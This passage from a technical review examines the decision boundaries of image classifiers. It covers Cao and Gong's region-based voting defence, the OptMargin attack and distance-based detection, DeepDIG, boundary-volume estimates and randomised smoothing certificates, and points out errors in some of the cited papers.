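Sampling can vary all the input dimensions at once. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) uses sampling as a defence. Its classifier draws 1,000 random points from a small cube around the input, labels each with an ordinary network and returns the most common label. Cao and Gong chose the cube's size by enlarging it until accuracy on clean validation images began to fall. The resulting cube let each pixel value change by up to 0.3 on MNIST and by up to 0.02, about five grey levels, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean test images stayed at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10.

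The vote reversed most attacks that make the smallest possible change. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack always fooled the ordinary networks, but it fooled the vote on only 19% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images when any wrong label counted as a success. When the attacker had to produce a chosen label, the rates were 0.2% on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10.

The vote usually gave the correct label, which also suggests that the misclassified region bulges towards the clean image, so that most random steps from the altered image lead out of it. The attack stops just past the boundary, so if the boundary were flat, slightly more than half of the cube around the altered image would have the wrong label and the vote would usually fail. Paiton and colleagues' measurements of mean curvature support this interpretation. The CIFAR-10 result is the better evidence, because many MNIST pixels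 are black and can only become brighter, which shifts the samples as well as spreading them out.

Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting that pushes the image farther past the boundary. With this setting high enough, the attack always produced the chosen label despite the vote, with changes about 70% larger on MNIST and 100% larger on CIFAR-10. These figures overstate the protection because the attack used the same setting for every image. When Cao and Gong kept the smallest successful change for each image, the attack still always succeeded, and the average change was only 32% larger on MNIST and 44% larger on CIFAR-10.

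The vote, like weak random noise, reveals little about the boundary near a clean image. Points in the CIFAR-10 cube are typically 0.64 from its centre, nearly six times the average length of the shortest successful attack, 0.11. But they vary little in any one direction, so a flat boundary 0.11 from the centre would be more than nine standard deviations away, and almost none of the points would cross it.

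### Adversarial examples that survive the vote

He et al. built an attack, OptMargin, to defeat this vote. It searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify 20 points: the altered image itself and 19 points around it in random perpendicular directions. If the network misclassifies all 20, it probably misclassifies most of the points between them too.

The attack was tested on 100 images from each dataset, with a vote over 100 samples. The table gives the share of images that each method labelled correctly.

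| Images | MNIST: network alone | MNIST: vote | CIFAR-10: network alone | CIFAR-10: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0% | 95% | 0% | 71% |
| OptMargin | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |

On CIFAR-10, OptMargin needed an average change of only 1.13 grey levels (root mean square), compared with 0.82 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On MNIST it needed 40, compared with about 19. The MNIST changes were visible, but people could still read the digits. OptMargin took up to eight minutes per image.

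He and colleagues then measured the distance to the boundary along many random directions. For MNIST they used 784 perpendicular directions and followed each both ways, for 1,568 measurements per image. For CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 directions. Around a typical image altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack, a small step in nearly every direction led back to the correct label, which is further evidence of a bulge. OptMargin's images were farther from the boundary in most directions, but not as far as clean images.

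Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from clean images along random directions on CIFAR-10 but closer on MNIST. Ford and colleagues also found that it didn't improve performance on noisy MNIST images.

These distances can be used to detect many attacks. He et al. trained a small network on the sorted distances and on how often the same neighbouring class appeared. For the ordinary MNIST network, this detector wrongly flagged 9.6% of clean images and missed 7.2% of OptMargin's adversarial images. A detector trained only on images from Carlini and Wagner's attack missed 74.1% of OptMargin's, so detectors might also miss new attacks. Measuring the distances in 1,000 directions took up to about 70 seconds per image.

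The search is too coarse to find misclassified regions thin enough to fit between two checks. On CIFAR-10, it checked the label only every two grey levels, more than twice the average change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed.

### Finding points on the boundary

*Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) introduced DeepDIG, a method that collects images that lie on the boundary between two chosen classes but still look real. For the digits 1 and 2, it first trains an autoencoder to redraw a 1 with small changes so that the network classifies it as a 2. A second autoencoder redraws the result so that the network classifies it as a 1 again. The two redrawn images lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. DeepDIG repeatedly halves the line between them until it reaches a point where the probabilities of the two classes differ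 by less than 0.0001.

The search fails if the network gives a midpoint a third label. On CIFAR-10, DeepDIG reached the boundary between automobiles and birds for 71% to 74% of its pairs, compared with 12% to 14% for random pairs of training images. On MNIST, it succeeded for about 99% of its pairs. However, the CIFAR-10 points had lost their colours, so they resembled real photographs less closely than intended.

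To measure the boundary's complexity, Karimi and colleagues drew straight lines between these points and counted how often the label changed along each line. If the boundary were flat, a line could cross it at most once. The score was about twice as high for convolutional networks as for fully connected ones, 0.037 against 0.018 on MNIST and 0.035 against 0.017 on Fashion-MNIST. The difference is suggestive, but each score comes from a single network and one pair of classes, so it isn't clear how much the scores would vary between seeds.

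On CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet scored 0.038 and a ResNet 0.035. Karimi and colleagues suggest that GoogLeNet's boundary is more complicated partly because it has too many parameters, but they report 6.2 million parameters for GoogLeNet and 21.3 million for the ResNet.

DeepDIG also finds only the parts of the boundary that small, plausible changes to training images reach, because its autoencoders learn to make such changes. The points it finds don't show how much of the boundary lies elsewhere.

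### Measuring the boundary's size

From the thin layer of points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, Burfitt and colleagues estimate the boundary's surface volume, which is the equivalent of length for a curve or area for a sheet. By a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939, the volume of such a layer around a smooth surface with surface volume $S$ is approximately

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx 2\varepsilon S,$$

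with further terms that depend on curvature and higher powers of $\varepsilon$. They estimate $V$ in a region $\mathcal{U}$ from the share of random points where an attack, here the fast gradient sign method, succeeds:

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx \text{Volume}(\mathcal{U}) \cdot P(\text{the attack changes the label within } \varepsilon).$$

For example, suppose a straight boundary of length 1 crosses a square with sides of length 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the layer covers 2% of the square, so about 2,000 of 100,000 random points should lie in it. Dividing 0.02 by the layer's width, $2\varepsilon$, gives the boundary's length of 1.

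With 100,000 sampled points, the standard error of the estimated share is at most 0.16 percentage points, regardless of the number of dimensions. But if the layer occupies only a tiny share of the region, the error can still be large relative to that share.

Burfitt and colleagues sample three zones: the whole cube of possible images, most of which has nothing to do with the classification task; small cubes around training images; and small cubes around points on the decision boundary. They find each boundary point by repeatedly halving the line between two training images from different classes. They omit the main results for the whole cube because those measurements were noisy and less informative.

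Ten networks were trained at each rate of dropout, which here meant randomly switching off units in the last hidden layer during training. In convolutional networks, the boundary volume around training images was usually lowest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The boundary volume between classes generally rose with dropout. Networks with better test accuracy therefore tended to have less boundary near the training images, but not everywhere.

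Results for fully connected networks were less consistent. On MNIST, the volume around training images was again lowest at a dropout rate of about 0.1, near the best accuracy. But as dropout increased, the volume between classes fell under one training algorithm and rose under another. On Fashion-MNIST, the best accuracy coincided with the largest volume between classes, while on CIFAR-10, three small peaks in accuracy coincided with three low points in that volume.

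Burfitt and colleagues conclude that the best accuracy occurs near a turning point in one of the two volumes. This finding is weak for fully connected networks, because the turning point can be a maximum or a minimum of either volume. Noisy curves have many turning points, so some would probably fall near the best accuracy by chance.

They also relate the two measures of distance incorrectly. Weyl's formula uses L2 distance, but the attack measures L-infinity distance. Their theorem gives the average ratio of L2 to L-infinity distance for a random flat surface as about $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.8, which is impossible because L2 distance is never smaller than L-infinity distance. The proof omits a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, and the correct ratio for CIFAR-10 is about 44.

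The missing factor is the same for every network on a given dataset, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. But the layers are much thicker than they seem. For the convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, the layer around training images extends 0.0025 in L-infinity distance, or about 0.11 in L2 distance, which is roughly the distance from a photograph to an ordinary network's boundary. The thin-layer approximation may therefore be inaccurate.

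Measuring the boundary's surface volume could in principle help test the claim that it is fractured, since many small cracks would add a great deal of surface. The test would need a linear classifier as a baseline and an attack that doesn't step over thin regions. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step, and Burfitt and colleagues point out that it often fails far from the data, where the gradient can be too small to compute.

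### Guaranteeing a ball without a boundary

The Lipschitz bound from the discussion of volume guarantees that the label doesn't change within $m/K$ of an image, but that radius can be tiny for a neural network. For a ReLU network, a ball around the image also contains no boundary if it stays inside the image's cell and on one side of any flat piece of boundary there. In the network with two hidden units, the image (0.6, 0.2) is 0.1 from the edge of its cell and 0.1 from the boundary, so this guarantees a radius of 0.1. Large networks have much smaller cells, and extending the ball across many of them again requires the heavy computation of an exact description.

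Randomised smoothing avoids this cost by replacing the network with a different classifier. Cohen and colleagues developed its standard form in 2019. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the label that the original network gives most often, much as Cao and Gong's vote does with a cube. If the most common label has probability at least $p_A$ and every other label has probability at most $p_B$, the smoothed classifier's label can't change within an L2 distance of

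$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ and $\Phi$ have the same meaning as in the earlier formulas for noise. With only two labels, or if we set $p_B$ to $1 - p_A$, this becomes $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the guaranteed radius is $0.25 \times 2.33$, or about 0.58.

The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the original network's boundary because it assumes the worst case. Moving the input also moves the cloud of noisy copies, and for a given share of wrong labels, the most common label loses its majority soonest if the wrong labels fill everything beyond a flat surface. Ford and colleagues' formula for estimating boundary distance from errors in noise gives the same number. This number is a guaranteed minimum for the smoothed classifier but only an estimate for the original network, because the formula assumes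 that network's boundary is flat.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used a lower bound on $p_A$ that has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Even if every copy gets the same label, this bound is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of the test images. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image, shifts each pixel value by about a third of a grey level.

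The guarantee doesn't apply to the original network, and smoothing can hide the kind of structure that Shu and colleagues describe. In the earlier example, thin misclassified sheets fill 1% of the space, so with $\sigma = 0.25$, about 99% of an image's noisy copies get the correct label. This gives the smoothed classifier a guaranteed radius of about 0.58, even though the original network misclassifies some point within 0.05 of every image.
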